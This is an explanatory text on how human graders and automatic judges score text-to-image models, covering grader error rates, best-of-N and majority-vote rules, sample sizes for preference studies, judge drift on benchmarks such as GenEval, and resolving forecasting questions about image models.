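The grader correctly rejects any one image with probability 0.95, and all ten images for a prompt with probability 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times:

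chance that a prompt passes = 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

To pass the test, the model needs three, four or five such prompts. There are ten ways to choose three prompts out of five and five ways to choose four:

chance that the model passes = 10 × 0.40³ × 0.60² + 5 × 0.40⁴ × 0.60 + 0.40⁵ = 0.32

A model with no ability therefore passes about 32 percent of the time, even though the grader grades 95 percent of its images correctly. The grader wrongly accepts an average of 2.5 of the 50 images, and three wrong acceptances are enough for a pass if they fall on different prompts. With a perfect grader, a model that could produce a correct image for 40 percent of prompts would have the same chance of passing, so a pass doesn't show which of the two models was tested.

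| Grading | Incorrect images accepted | Chance that a prompt passes | Chance that the model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grader, wrong on 5% | 5% | 40% | 32% |
| One grader, wrong on 1% | 1% | 10% | 0.8% |
| Majority of three independent graders, each wrong on 5% | 0.7% | 7% | 0.3% |

Cutting wrong acceptances from 5 percent to 1 percent makes a false pass about 40 times rarer, because the test needs three false successes and each has become about four times rarer. The majority vote reduces wrong acceptances further, to about 0.7 percent (3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³), because at least two of the three graders have to make the same mistake.

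The number of attempts matters as much as the grader. With 100 images per prompt instead of ten, a grader who wrongly accepts only 1 percent of them would accept at least one image for 63 percent of the prompts, and the hopeless model would pass the test 74 percent of the time. A best-of-N result therefore means little unless readers know N and roughly how often the graders wrongly accept an image.

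### When three graders make the same mistake

The figure of 0.3 percent is right only if the graders' mistakes are independent, meaning that one person's wrong acceptance doesn't make another's more likely. That assumption is reasonable for slips of attention but not for borderline images. If the model puts the red cup in front of the two green books and slightly to the left, a grader who accepts it probably does so because it looks nearly right, and it will look nearly right to the others too.

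In each row below, a single grader still wrongly accepts 5 percent of all images. The rows differ only in how those mistakes are spread across the images. In the last three rows, the images are either clear failures, which nobody accepts, or near misses, which each grader accepts with the stated probability.

| Where the wrong acceptances fall | Images the majority of three accepts | Chance that the model passes |
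|---|---|---|
| Evenly on all images | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| On a fifth of the images, each accepted 25% of the time | 3.1% | 13% |
| On a tenth of the images, each accepted 50% of the time | 5% | 32% |
| On a sixteenth of the images, each accepted 80% of the time | 5.6% | 38% |

A majority vote moves the verdict towards what most graders think, so it helps only when most graders are right. If each grader accepts a near miss half the time, a majority of three also accepts it half the time, so the extra graders don't make the verdict more accurate. If most people would accept the near miss, voting is worse than using a single grader, because the majority outvotes the occasional strict grader who would have caught the error.

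The table assumes that near misses are spread randomly over the five prompts. If they all came from one prompt, the model could never pass, because it would still be two successes short. Requiring success on several prompts protects against one badly worded prompt, but not against a criterion that is too loose on every prompt.

A single grader's general leniency has a similar effect. Suppose half of all graders wrongly accept 1 percent of images and the other half accept 9 percent, for an average of 5 percent. If one grader judges all 50 images, the hopeless model has a 0.8 percent chance of passing with a strict grader and a 70 percent chance with a lenient one, so the verdict depends mainly on which grader is assigned.

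Requiring all three graders to accept an image would let fewer near misses through. When each grader accepts them half the time, all three accept only one in eight, and the model's chance of passing drops from 32 to 1.4 percent. But the rule would also reject more correct images. If each grader independently accepts a correct image 95 percent of the time, all three accept it only 86 percent of the time.

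### How a correct image can fail

The all-elements-correct rule fails many correct images even with one grader. The prompt about the cup and the books had five elements. If an image gets all five right and the grader accepts each independently with probability 0.95, the image passes with probability 0.95⁵, or 77 percent, so the rule fails almost a quarter of such images. With 12 elements, as in the text about the dog on the sofa, it would fail 46 percent.

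This calculation also assumes that the grader's mistakes on the five elements are independent. If they all fell on the same few images, perhaps the blurred ones, 95 percent of correct images would pass, compared with 75 percent if no image had more than one mistake. Shared causes of error therefore make the all-elements rule reject fewer correct images, although they make a majority vote less reliable.

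When three graders each check five elements of an image, the order of voting and combining matters. If they take a majority vote on each element and then require all five to pass, a correct image passes 96 percent of the time, assuming the graders' mistakes are independent. If each grader first decides whether the whole image passes and they then vote on the three verdicts, it passes only 87 percent of the time, because each grader has five chances to wrongly fail the image before the vote. Both methods use the same grades and take the same work, so researchers who collect answers element by element should also vote element by element.

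In return, the rule rarely passes bad images. If one of the five elements is wrong and the grader misses that fault 5 percent of the time, the image passes about 4 percent of the time. If two are wrong, it passes about 0.2 percent of the time.

Researchers often combine the two rules, for example by requiring every element of an image to be right but only one image in ten to pass. If exactly one of the ten is correct, the grader has a 77 percent chance of accepting it. If three are correct, the chance of accepting at least one of them rises to 99 percent. Wrong rejections therefore have little effect on a capable model's result under a best-of-ten rule, but they can cause a model that rarely succeeds to fail despite producing a correct image.

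### The right rule depends on the use

Marcus and colleagues argued in 2022 that the right measure of success depends on what people want the system for. If a graphic artist will choose one image from several, perhaps to edit it, it is reasonable to judge the system by its best result out of ten, or even a hundred. AI that people can trust where safety is at stake has to meet a much higher standard.

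In their own results, five of the 14 prompts produced at least one correct image and none produced ten correct ones, so the same images and grades gave DALL-E 2 a score of 36 percent by the artist's standard and zero by the strictest one.

A best-of-ten rule also hides how often the model succeeds. Only one image each of the flowered basketball and the elephant behind the tree was correct. For the couple in the rain without umbrellas, Marcus and colleagues counted six correct images in the first run. They got five when they ran the prompt again as an oil painting, and only two in a third run, which probably used the same wording as the second. All three runs pass under best-of-ten, but only the first would pass if more than half of the images had to be correct.

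Repeated runs increase N. If each run produces ten images, someone who runs a prompt three times and reports that the model succeeded has used a best-of-30 rule. Rewording a prompt until the model succeeds also increases N. An artist can fairly test a model this way, since they would do the same at work, but the result isn't comparable with one from ten images and one wording.

The 2022 paper doesn't discuss how the argument from use depends on who grades the image. An artist who picks an image is also its grader, and the image only has to satisfy them. If they are content with a cup that stands slightly too far forward, they haven't accepted the image wrongly. But when researchers use best-of-ten to support a public claim about what a model can do, a lenient grader can mislead people who rely on the claim and had no part in choosing the image. The rule is therefore safer for describing how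 useful a tool is than for proving that a model has an ability.

Marcus and colleagues don't say what the higher standard should be. Requiring all ten images to be right would not be enough to show that a system is safe, because a model that fails on 26 percent of its images would still produce ten correct ones in a row about 5 percent of the time. To rule out a failure rate of 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, testers would need about 300 images without a failure. But in a test of that size, a grader who wrongly rejected even 1 percent of correct images would fail a perfect model 95 percent of the time, so testers would need to check every rejected image again.

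### How large a difference the test should find

When the question is which of two models is better, the number of grades needed depends first on how far apart the models are. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a simple formula for studies in which people see one output from each model and choose the better one:

judgments needed ≈ 2.63 / margin²

The margin is the share of people who prefer the better model, minus one half. The formula gives the number of judgments needed for a 90 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, leaving out ties. Halving the margin quadruples that number. If 70 percent prefer the better model, about 66 judgments are enough. At 60 percent the number is 263, at 55 percent about 1,050, and at 52 percent over 6,500.

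Lee used mainly chat data but also checked Pick-a-Pic, a collection of people's choices between generated images. In 14.2 percent of its comparisons, the preferred side's share was at most ten points above an even split. Detecting a preference that small would take at least 263 judgments. A smaller study that finds no difference between two such models hasn't shown that they are equally good.

Lee suggests planning a study with a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments. In his example, 56 percent of 50 judgments favour one model, and the formula gives a required sample of 731 judgments. But with 50 judgments, the true share could easily be anywhere between 42 and 70 percent. At 70 percent the study would need only 66 judgments, and at 42 percent the other model would be the better one. Such a pilot can identify an obvious winner but gives little guidance on how many judgments a close contest needs.

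The formula treats judgments as independent, and Lee's appendix shows how quickly this can fail. If n judgments share a correlation ρ, they carry only as much information as this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

The effective number of judgments never exceeds 1/ρ, however large n becomes. With a correlation of 0.001, it stays below 1,000, so a contest at 55 percent, which needs about 1,050, could never be settled. This is a worst case, because it puts all the judgments into a single correlated group. In chat data, Lee found almost no correlation between judgments of the same prompt. But that check didn't group the judgments by person, so it can't rule out that each grader brings the same habits to every prompt. This is a much greater concern for a study in which three people do all the grading than for a website with thousands of visitors.

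### More prompts or more grades per image

A study with money for 600 grades of each model can use 600 prompts with one grade per image, or 200 prompts with three. For a model's average score, and leaving aside the habits of individual graders, the uncertainty has two parts:

variance of the average = (variance between prompts / number of prompts) + (variance between graders of one image / total number of grades)

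Suppose both variances are 1 on a five-point scale. With 600 prompts and one grade each, the standard error is 0.06 points. With 200 prompts and three grades each, it is 0.08, and with 24 prompts and 25 grades each, it is 0.21. The second part of the formula is the same in all three cases because the total number of grades is fixed, so only the number of prompts makes a difference. (For their four image models, Otani and colleagues put the number needed for a stable ranking at over 500 prompts in one passage and over 100 in another.)

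*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) gives the same advice, based on real grades of machine translations rather than images. Professional translators marked the errors in 181 documents translated by 15 English–German systems and 13 English–Chinese systems. Three people rated every system's version of each document. The researchers then simulated nearly 140,000 smaller studies by drawing from these ratings, and checked whether the studies agreed about which systems were better.

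Stable ranking probability is the proportion of cases in which a second study, run in the same way as the first, confirms the first study's ranking. The second study confirms the ranking if it puts every pair of systems that differed significantly in the first study in the same order.

Rating many documents once each gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice each. Who rated which translations mattered even more. For English–German, rankings were about twice as stable when the same person rated every system's translation of a document as when the researchers assigned translations to raters without restriction. With one rater per document, a strict rater marks down all the systems alike, so the strictness largely cancels out of the comparison. For images, one person would grade every model's picture of the cup and the books, and another would grade every model's picture for the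 next prompt.

Riley and colleagues also recommend giving all graders an equal share of the work, but their evidence is mixed. Equal shares made the English–German rankings more stable but the English–Chinese rankings less stable. The Chinese graders agreed less than the German graders about single documents (an average rank correlation of 0.29, compared with 0.40) but more about the overall order of the systems (0.85, compared with 0.69). The researchers blame noise in the ratings of single documents and advise better training and clearer guidelines.

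The advice to collect one rating per item is based on grading by experts who knew the task well, and Riley and colleagues warn that it may not suit other kinds of graders. Online workers who look at an image for 12 seconds make more slips, so a second grade would remove more noise. A stable ranking can also be wrong, for example if every grader prefers sharp photographs whatever the prompt asked for.

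### Why other simulations ask for 25 grades per item

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, seem to give the opposite advice. They found that even five to ten ratings per item are often too few. In their simulations with 1,000 items, separating two similar models by one common measure took at least 25 ratings per item, or 25,000 in total. For a fixed budget, they suggest it can be better to use fewer items and collect as many as 100 ratings for each.

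The researchers used people's ratings of how toxic or offensive online comments and tweets were, usually five per text, so the data were again not images. They fitted statistical distributions to these ratings and generated artificial data with any number of items and raters. One artificial model drew its ratings from the same distribution as people's, the other drew from a slightly different one, and the test had to detect the difference.

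The two studies disagree mainly because they score models differently. Riley and colleagues averaged the grades each system's output received, so a grade that is too high for one document can cancel one that is too low for another. Homan and colleagues measured the distance between a model's average rating for each item and people's average rating for the same item. Because a distance is never negative, noise in either direction adds to it, and reducing that noise requires more ratings per item. When they instead counted the items on which each model came closer to people, adding items helped more than adding ratings per item.

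A benchmark that reports what share of a model's images passed is closer to the translation study, so its makers should spend their money on prompts. The 25 ratings are more relevant to researchers testing whether a program can reproduce people's average grade for each image. Homan and colleagues say that others could adapt their method to ratings of generated output, but the numbers would have to come from new data.

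Their simulations also treated each rating as coming from a new person. Real graders judge many items, and their strictness carries over from one to the next. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) examined the effect of including this in the calculation. It used three collections of text: 350 conversations, all rated for safety by the same 123 people; about 108,000 online comments, rated for toxicity in batches of 20; and 4,554 texts, rated for offensiveness by people from 21 countries.

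The researchers repeatedly drew new samples from these ratings in two ways. The first picked ratings for each item separately, ignoring who gave them. The second picked people and kept each person's ratings together across items. For the safety conversations, ignoring the raters' identities made the evidence that the models differ look stronger than it was. With 5,000 ratings and the majority label as the standard, the lowest *p*-value for any tested number of raters per item was 0.019 with the first method and 0.045 with the second, where a lower value means stronger apparent evidence of a difference.

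For the toxic comments, the number of ratings needed for a significant result rose from 500 to 2,500 on several measures and from 500 to 1,000 on others. The researchers call the larger increase fivefold, but they tested only a few fixed numbers of ratings, including 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500, so the true increase could be anywhere from twofold to tenfold.

Pandita and colleagues conclude that people who build evaluation datasets should seriously consider having more raters for each item. Their results support this for measures that compare whole distributions of ratings, but less clearly for simple verdicts. When they scored the toxicity data by the majority label, one rating per item was the most efficient choice whether or not they tracked the raters, though the total number of ratings had to grow. This fits the advice from translation, with the addition that a few people who grade everything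 are a poor substitute for many people who each grade a little.

In the earlier example of 600 prompts with one grade each, suppose graders' general strictness varies with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The standard error of a model's average then rises from 0.06 to 0.14 if six people share the work, but only to 0.07 if 60 people do. Adding prompts would barely help the study with six graders, because most of its uncertainty comes from which six people were chosen. If the same people also grade the competing model, most of this error disappears from the comparison, but it stays in each model's own score. A claim that one model beats another therefore needs fewer graders than a claim that a model passes 80 percent of prompts.

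*Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* provides some direct evidence from images. It compared the ranking of models by all graders with the rankings by random groups of graders, using 50 groups of each size. With four graders, the rank correlation was above 0.8 for every skill. Rankings for comparisons between objects stabilized with fewer graders than those for style and scenery.

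This is a lenient test. Each small group's grades are included in the full result it is compared with, which raises the correlation. In a ranking of four models, swapping two neighbouring models also still leaves a correlation of 0.8. Four trained graders may be enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but the result doesn't show that they can identify the best model when the top two are close.

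### A verdict on one image

Having many prompts doesn't help when the verdict depends on a single image, as it can under a best-of-ten rule. Suppose 90 percent of people would accept the image. The majority vote of three randomly chosen graders then matches the view of most people 97 percent of the time. If only 60 percent would accept it, the vote matches just 65 percent of the time, and it takes about 65 graders to reach 95 percent.

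*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes a study that planned for this. The researchers wanted generated faces that reliably look AI-made, so their graders judged appearance, not prompt alignment. People rated each face from 0 to 100, and a face qualified only if the whole 95 percent interval around its average was above 60. Assuming a standard deviation of 20 points among individual ratings, the researchers calculated that they needed about 40 ratings per image. They collected 6,760 ratings of 180 images from 169 people, or about 38 per image.

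With forty ratings, the margin of error is about six points, so a face with an average of 67 qualifies and one with an average of 65 doesn't. This study could leave faces between 60 and 66 unclassified because it had plenty of others to choose from. A test with a fixed set of images can't set the doubtful ones aside so easily. If exactly half of all people would accept an image, its majority verdict is a coin toss whether there are three graders or 3,001.

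## Automatic judges measured against people

An automatic judge is a program that grades images in place of people. Benchmarks use them mainly because people are slow. *NegT2IBench* scored 211,200 images with an average of 4.66 questions each, so having three people grade each image would have required almost three million answers. The benchmark's own program takes 0.78 seconds per image, or about two days for all of them on one graphics processor.

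### How the judges work

An early kind of judge, such as CLIPScore, turns the prompt and the image into two lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. This produces a single score for the whole prompt, so people can't tell from it what went wrong. *NegT2IBench* tested six scores of this general kind, including some that predict which image people will prefer. The best had a rank correlation of only 0.28 with people's grades.

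Other judges use object detectors, programs that find and outline the objects in a picture. For "a red cup to the left of two green books", the detector must find one cup and two books. A second program compares each outlined object with a list of colours, and a simple rule checks that the cup is to the left of the books. The image passes only if every check succeeds. These judges can grade only what their rules cover. *NegT2IBench* covers only 79 kinds of object, not including people, and no simple rule could determine whether one robot is helping another.

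The third kind is a vision-language model, which takes an image and a written question and answers in words. Researchers can ask it one question about the whole prompt or one about each element. These models can check far more than a detector's rules cover, but their answers sometimes describe things that aren't in the picture.

Researchers test all three kinds against people's grades, because a generated image usually has no other answer key. *DynEval*, for example, supports its judge by reporting a higher overall correlation with human judgments across 11 benchmarks than earlier judges had. A judge that does well on such a test can still miss the same errors as the human graders, who may not know, for instance, what a bottle of Irn-Bru looks like.

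### When a machine matches the majority better than a person does

*NegT2IBench* used the majority answer of three graders on each element as the standard for its 600 graded images. The table compares one person, the benchmark's detector and the best of eight vision-language models against that standard. The last column shows how well each judge ranked the images by the share of elements each image got right.

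| Judge | Compared with | Kappa, pass or fail | Rank correlation, share of elements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | The other two people | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Detector | All three people | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | All three people | 0.74 | 0.63 |

Both automatic judges seem to grade better than a person when measured by kappa, but they had an easier target to match. They were compared with the majority vote of three people, in which two can outvote a third's mistake. People were compared with each other in pairs, where no majority can settle a disagreement.

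Suppose half of all images are correct, and three people grade them, each right 90 percent of the time, independently of the others. The majority of the three is then right 97 percent of the time. A machine that is also right 90 percent of the time matches that majority on 88 percent of images, for a kappa of 0.76. One of the three people, compared with the other two with ties broken at random, matches them on only 82 percent, for a kappa of 0.64. The machine and the person are equally accurate, but the gap between their kappas is larger than the one in the study.

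The researchers acknowledge that a kappa above 0.66 doesn't mean a machine is more reliable than a person. A fairer test would compare the machine with the same pairs of graders. People were ahead on the share of elements correct, even with the harder target. The detector's result may also be slightly too high, because the researchers set some of its thresholds on 140 human-graded images that seem to come from the same 600.

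The detector disagreed with the majority on about one image in eight. It passed 46 images that people rejected and failed 31 that they accepted. These errors partly cancelled, so its overall pass rate of 36.8 percent was close to the 34.3 percent from people. A judge can therefore estimate a model's score well even if it judges individual images poorly.

Agreement with people cannot show that an automatic judge grades better than they do. If the judge spots a sixth finger that all three graders missed, its correct answer counts as a mistake. To show that the judge is better, researchers would need images whose contents they know without asking graders, such as scenes a program drew from a list of objects.

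### Rewording the question

In *NegT2IBench*, people answered every question in positive form, so for "a non-wooden bench" they said whether the bench was wooden. The vision-language models first answered the same questions, then answered a second version in which only the questions about negated statements changed, to negative form ("is the bench non-wooden?").

Kappa fell for all eight models, by between 0.01 and 0.19. It dropped from 0.74 to 0.67 for Qwen3-VL-32B and from 0.69 to 0.50 for InternVL3.5-8B. InternVL3.5-38B, though much larger, still lost 0.17. A model that handled negation correctly would reverse its answer whenever the question was reversed. Qwen3-VL-32B did this for 77.5 percent of elements and Qwen2.5-VL-7B for only 40.7 percent. For most elements, then, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the same answer to opposite questions.

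Asking one question about the whole prompt lowered agreement even more. Kappa for Qwen3-VL-32B was 0.48 with this question and 0.74 with separate questions about each element. Part of this difference may be because the human standard also came from separate questions.

The experiment shows that an agreement figure applies only to the judge and the questions that were tested together, so researchers who reword the questions need to check the judge against people again. It doesn't show that machines are more sensitive to wording than people, because nobody gave people the negative questions.

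The detector doesn't take questions as input, so wording can't affect it, but it still needs a rule for borderline images. When two objects are at nearly the same depth, the program counts neither as in front of the other, so the image fails "in front of" but passes "not in front of". Of the negated depth statements that passed, 55.5 percent passed only because of this rule. That largely explains why models scored slightly higher on "not in front of" and "not behind" than on the positive versions, although they did worse on negation in every other category.

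### Marking the evidence before answering

*GenOlympiad* judges images with a vision-language model and exact rules. Its 801 prompts are deliberately hard, such as one for 23 dice that add up to 131. Vision-language models often make mistakes when asked directly whether an image matches such a prompt, so the judge first draws a box around each die. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from Google, then checks whether the boxes are in the right places. The process repeats until they are or the attempts run out. An ordinary program then counts the boxes and adds up the numbers.

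To test this judge, the researchers recruited 41 people online and had three of them answer each of 365 questions about images from five models. The judge's pass or fail matched the majority on 348 questions (95.3 percent). Passes and failures were almost equally common, so this agreement gives a kappa of about 0.91. In 13 of the 17 disagreements, the judge failed an image on a question where the majority passed it, so the judge was slightly too strict.

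On the 117 questions that required marked evidence, the vision-language model matched people on only 80 (68.4 percent) when it answered directly, but on 107 (91.5 percent) with the marks. These questions seem to be part of the 234 that the study classed as hard. If so, they account for all ten of the judge's disagreements with people on hard questions. Anyone using the judge mainly for counting should therefore expect agreement closer to 91.5 than 95.3 percent.

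This test measures only how well the judge answers its questions. Claude Opus 5, a language model, wrote the evaluation programs that contain the questions, and the same scoring rules turned both the judge's and the people's answers into passes and failures. If a question leaves out something the prompt asked for, people and the judge can agree completely and still pass an image that doesn't match the prompt.

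The researchers then had GPT-5.6 and GPT-4.1 answer the same questions as the judge. Any two of the three models agreed on 96.7 to 97.6 percent of them, slightly more often than the judge agreed with people. If each model independently differed from people on about 5 percent of questions, two models would agree on only about 91 percent. The models probably make many of the same mistakes, so a second model is a weak check on the first.

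The best text-to-image model on the benchmark, Nano Banana Pro, got a strict score of 23.9 and a relaxed score of 40.0. GPT-6 Astra, which draws by writing code for a web page, got 40.5 and 56.1. These scores apply only to very hard prompts, because the researchers discarded prompts that several leading models could handle.

### Images the judge can't measure

If the marks are still wrong after the last attempt, *GenOlympiad* removes that task from the model's score. This can happen when objects are too small, overlap or blend into the background, or when text is unreadable. Leaving these images out avoids unreliable grades, but weaker models generally lost more images. Across 25 models, the share of failed measurements had a rank correlation of −0.92 with the strict score.

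Suppose a weak model gets 40 of 800 images right, and the judge can't measure 200 of the wrong ones. Removing those 200 raises the model's score from 5 to 6.7 percent, an increase of a third. If a strong model gets 200 right and has 40 wrong images the judge can't measure, removing those 40 raises its score from 25 to 26.3 percent, an increase of a twentieth. If most of the removed images are wrong, removing them makes weak models look better than they are.

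But some of the removed images may be correct. The researchers point out that the judge can fail on partly hidden objects even when they are not errors, and a good picture of a crowded table might contain many such objects. Readers could judge the effect of removing images if benchmarks reported two more scores, one that counts every removed image as a failure and one that counts it as a pass. For a model that scores 23.9 percent after a tenth of its images have been removed, these scores would be 21.5 and 31.5 percent.

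Removal also means that two models' scores may come from different sets of prompts. A fairer comparison would use only the prompts on which the judge could measure both models.

### From single questions to whole images

A judge that answers most questions correctly can give many images the wrong verdict. *KnowVis* tests whether images show facts correctly, such as how a convex lens bends parallel rays of light, and an image passes only if it meets every requirement. The verdicts of its judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, matched people's on 94.5 percent of single questions but only 88.1 percent of 480 whole images. Kappa was 0.82 for single questions and 0.76 for whole images.

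The drop could have been much larger. A sample of 50 of these cases averaged nearly six required questions each, so if the judge's mistakes were independent, it would answer every question correctly for only about 72 percent of images. Whole-image agreement was higher because several mistakes can fall on one image, and because a mistake doesn't change the verdict if the image also fails another question.

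The judge was also more likely to miss a fault than these percentages suggest. Most elements were correct, so a judge could often agree with people by passing nearly everything. The judge caught 80 percent of the answers that people had marked as failures.

When the researchers ran the same judge again with the same settings, agreement on single questions fell from 94.5 to 91.7 percent, so disagreements rose by about half. The share of faults it caught fell to 74 percent. The ranking of ten image models changed less. The top two kept their places, and no model moved by more than two positions. A small difference between two published scores could therefore come from the judge's inconsistency.

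Some disagreements may also come from doubtful human answers. Five people independently answered 288 of the *KnowVis* questions, with an alpha of 0.77. All five agreed on 83 percent of the questions. When a judge differs from the human answer on one of the other questions, it isn't clear that the judge is wrong.

### How a judge drifts as models improve

A judge that matched people well when a benchmark was new may not match them a few years later. *GenEval* (2023), by Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, uses a fixed detector to check objects, counts, colours and positions. According to *GenOlympiad*, top scores rose from 0.61 in 2023 to about 0.90 for recent models. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) argue that these scores have drifted from human judgment. In their abstract, they report an error of up to 17.7 percent for current models and cite a large human study.

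Part of this drift would happen even if the detector's error rates stayed the same. Suppose a judge always rejects 10 percent of correct images and accepts 5 percent of incorrect ones.

| Images that are really correct | Score from the judge | Error in the score | Share of the judge's rejections that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 4 points | 14% |
| 80% | 73% | 7 points | 30% |
| 95% | 86% | 9 points | 67% |
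| 99% | 89% | 10 points | 91% |

As the model improves, the judge wrongly rejects more correct images and wrongly accepts fewer incorrect ones to offset them. The score levels off near 90 percent, and a reader could mistake the judge's limit for the model's. Real detectors can also get worse at the task, because new models draw objects in ways the detectors weren't trained to recognize.

The 2026 audit in *EPIC* fits this pattern. GPT-5.5 accepted 190 of the 227 images that GenEval's detector had rejected. The share accepted ranged from 71 percent in the single-colour test to 100 percent (19 images) in the tests for one or two objects. The detector had found no backpack in an image for the prompt "a photo of a backpack", and had counted two apples in another image instead of three. It had also rejected a red apple as pink, though careful people might disagree about that case.

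As the table shows, most of a judge's rejections can be mistakes simply because the image model is very good, so the audit doesn't prove that the detector has become worse. The published pass rates imply that the detector graded about 2,200 images in all, so the 190 reversals are roughly 9 percent of them, close to the fixed error rate in the example.

The auditor was itself a model, and it may have been too lenient. In *KnowVis*, GPT-5.5 caught only 69 percent of the answers that people had failed, and the published figures imply that it wrongly failed about 3 percent of those that people had passed. If it made mistakes at the same rates in the audit, about 46 of the 227 images were wrong, rather than the 37 it rejected. The detector would still have been wrong to fail about 80 percent of the images. This estimate is rough because the two tasks differ, and a few hours of human grading would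 be better evidence.

The images also came only from the system that *EPIC* proposed. That system had scored 90.0 percent on GenEval, behind two competitors at about 96 percent. Accepting all 190 reversals would raise its score to about 98 percent, but nobody audited the competitors' failures, so the audit can't show which system was best.

Kamath and colleagues also introduced GenEval 2, a harder benchmark with 800 prompts that each contain three to ten visual requirements. Its scoring method, Soft-TIFA, uses a vision-language model to estimate the probability that an image meets each requirement, then averages these probabilities. The type of average greatly affects the score. The model FLUX.2-Klein-9B scored 85 percent on the original GenEval. In the *EPIC* tests on GenEval 2, it scored 79 percent with the ordinary average and 34 percent with the geometric mean, which multiplies the probabilities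 and takes a root, so one very low value pulls down the whole score.

Neither figure is the share of images that meet every requirement. Suppose the judge gives four of an image's five requirements a 0.99 probability of being met and the fifth 0.01. The ordinary average is 0.79 and the geometric mean is 0.39, but if the requirements are independent, the chance that all five are met is about 0.01.

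Kamath and colleagues report that Soft-TIFA matches human judgment better than VQAScore, which grades the whole prompt with one question, and argue that Soft-TIFA is less likely to drift. This is plausible because a simple question, such as how many cups are in the image, should stay easy even when prompts become more complicated. But it is a prediction about models that didn't exist yet. The researchers say that avoiding drift is far from guaranteed, and they call for continual audits.

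Replacing an old detector with a better one can reduce drift, but scores from before and after the change aren't comparable. To measure progress over several years, researchers therefore need to keep the old images and grade them again with the new judge.

### Sending uncertain images to people

A benchmark can also divide the grading between machines and people. *GenPuzzle* (Zhao, Song and Wang, 2026) tested whether image models can solve visual puzzles by drawing the answer. The models receive a picture of the puzzle and an instruction, so the task isn't purely text-to-image. A program checks the sudoku grids after a transcription step, and a vision-language model judges the less regular puzzles. In matchstick puzzles, the judge flags an image for human review if important parts are hard to read or if the image seems to show a valid solution missing from the answer key.

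The researchers chose their judge by comparing three candidates' scores with human scores for the same images, on a scale from 0 to 100. Gemini 3.1 Pro differed from the human scores by an average of 5.7 points, GPT-5.5 by 9.4 and Qwen3-VL by 23.6. A model from the Qwen3-VL family had been the best judge in *NegT2IBench*, so a judge's good agreement with people on one task is little reason to trust it on another.

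These errors are for each image model's average score on each type of puzzle, so they don't show how often the judge was wrong about a single image. Overall, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored all three image models about three points higher than people did. It therefore ranked them in the same order as people, but anyone using its scores to check whether a model had reached 40 points would have been wrong about the best one, which got 40.6 from the judge and 37.5 from people.

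Zhao and colleagues conclude that the judge is suitable for overall scores but shouldn't fully replace people, because ambiguous images still need human review. Having people review such images is better than removing them, as *GenOlympiad* does, or passing them by rule, as *NegT2IBench* does with some negated statements. But reviewers can disagree, so the benchmark still needs a clear criterion and enough graders.

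Flagging also misses images that the judge grades wrongly without signaling uncertainty, as GenEval's detector did when it found no backpack. To estimate how often this happens, researchers can have people grade a random sample of the unflagged images. If the judge is wrong on 10 percent of them, a sample of 200 estimates that rate to within about four percentage points. Repeating the check for each new image model would show whether the judge has begun to drift.

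## Writing and resolving forecasting questions about image models

In a forecasting question, people estimate how likely a future event is, such as a model drawing a certain scene by a certain date. Resolution is the official decision on the outcome, and it determines who wins a bet or how well a forecaster scores. When the evidence is a picture, someone has to grade it, so forecasters need to predict how the grader will judge it as well as what the technology will be able to do.

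### How grading enters a forecast

Three probabilities are enough to describe the problem. Let c be the chance that the capability will exist by the deadline, s the chance that the graders accept it if it does, and f the chance that they accept it if it doesn't:

chance of YES = c × s + (1 − c) × f

Suppose two forecasters both put c at 0.8, but one expects a lenient grader and the other a strict one.

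| Grader | s | f | Chance of YES | Chance the capability exists after a YES | Chance the capability exists after a NO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.9 | 0.2 | 76% | 95% | 33% |
| Strict | 0.6 | 0.02 | 48% | 99% | 62% |

The forecasters agree completely about the technology, but their forecasts differ by 28 points. The last column matters to anyone who later cites the result, because the capability probably still exists after a NO from the strict grader. Even when the capability exists, this grader answers NO 40 percent of the time.

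Wrong acceptances matter most when the capability is unlikely. In the earlier test with five prompts and ten images each, a model with no ability passed 32 percent of the time when one grader wrongly accepted 5 percent of images, so f was 0.32. If c is 0.1 and s is 0.9, the chance of YES is then 38 percent, and about three in four YES resolutions would be wrong. With three independent graders and a majority vote, f fell to 0.003. The chance of YES is then 9 percent, and nearly every YES would be correct.

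### Who decides

The simplest arrangement is for the person who wrote the question to resolve it, as with *Instant deepfakes of anyone (doing anything) by the end of 2027?* on Manifold, a site where people bet play money. Authors know what they meant to ask, and traders can ask them in advance how they would rule on a particular picture. But an author is a single grader whose strictness traders have to guess, and may also have a stake in the result. The deepfakes question's author bets on NO and promises to explain the ruling publicly. An explanation lets traders object to a bad ruling, but it can't show whether someone with no bet would have judged the picture differently.

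Question authors can also rely on other people's opinions. Manifold's *Will OpenAI release an image model better than DALL-E 3 in 2024?*, which resolved NO, required that OpenAI and commentators generally consider the new model better over a broad range of prompts. This reduces the influence of the author's taste, but OpenAI has a reason to praise its products, and the author still decides which commentators count.

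At Metaculus, a forecasting site that isn't a betting market, only administrators can resolve questions. They follow the written criteria, which they liken to a legal contract, whenever possible. They can interpret many questions consistently, and they usually gain nothing from a particular answer. Instead of yes or no, they can resolve a question as Ambiguous when it is unclear what happened, or as Annulled when the facts are clear but a key assumption has failed. Neither result counts towards anyone's score.

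When an image is borderline, the facts are clear because everyone can see the picture, but the criterion doesn't determine whether it passes. Annulling such a question is fair to both sides. If staff do this often, though, forecasters' records will mostly cover questions that were easy to grade.

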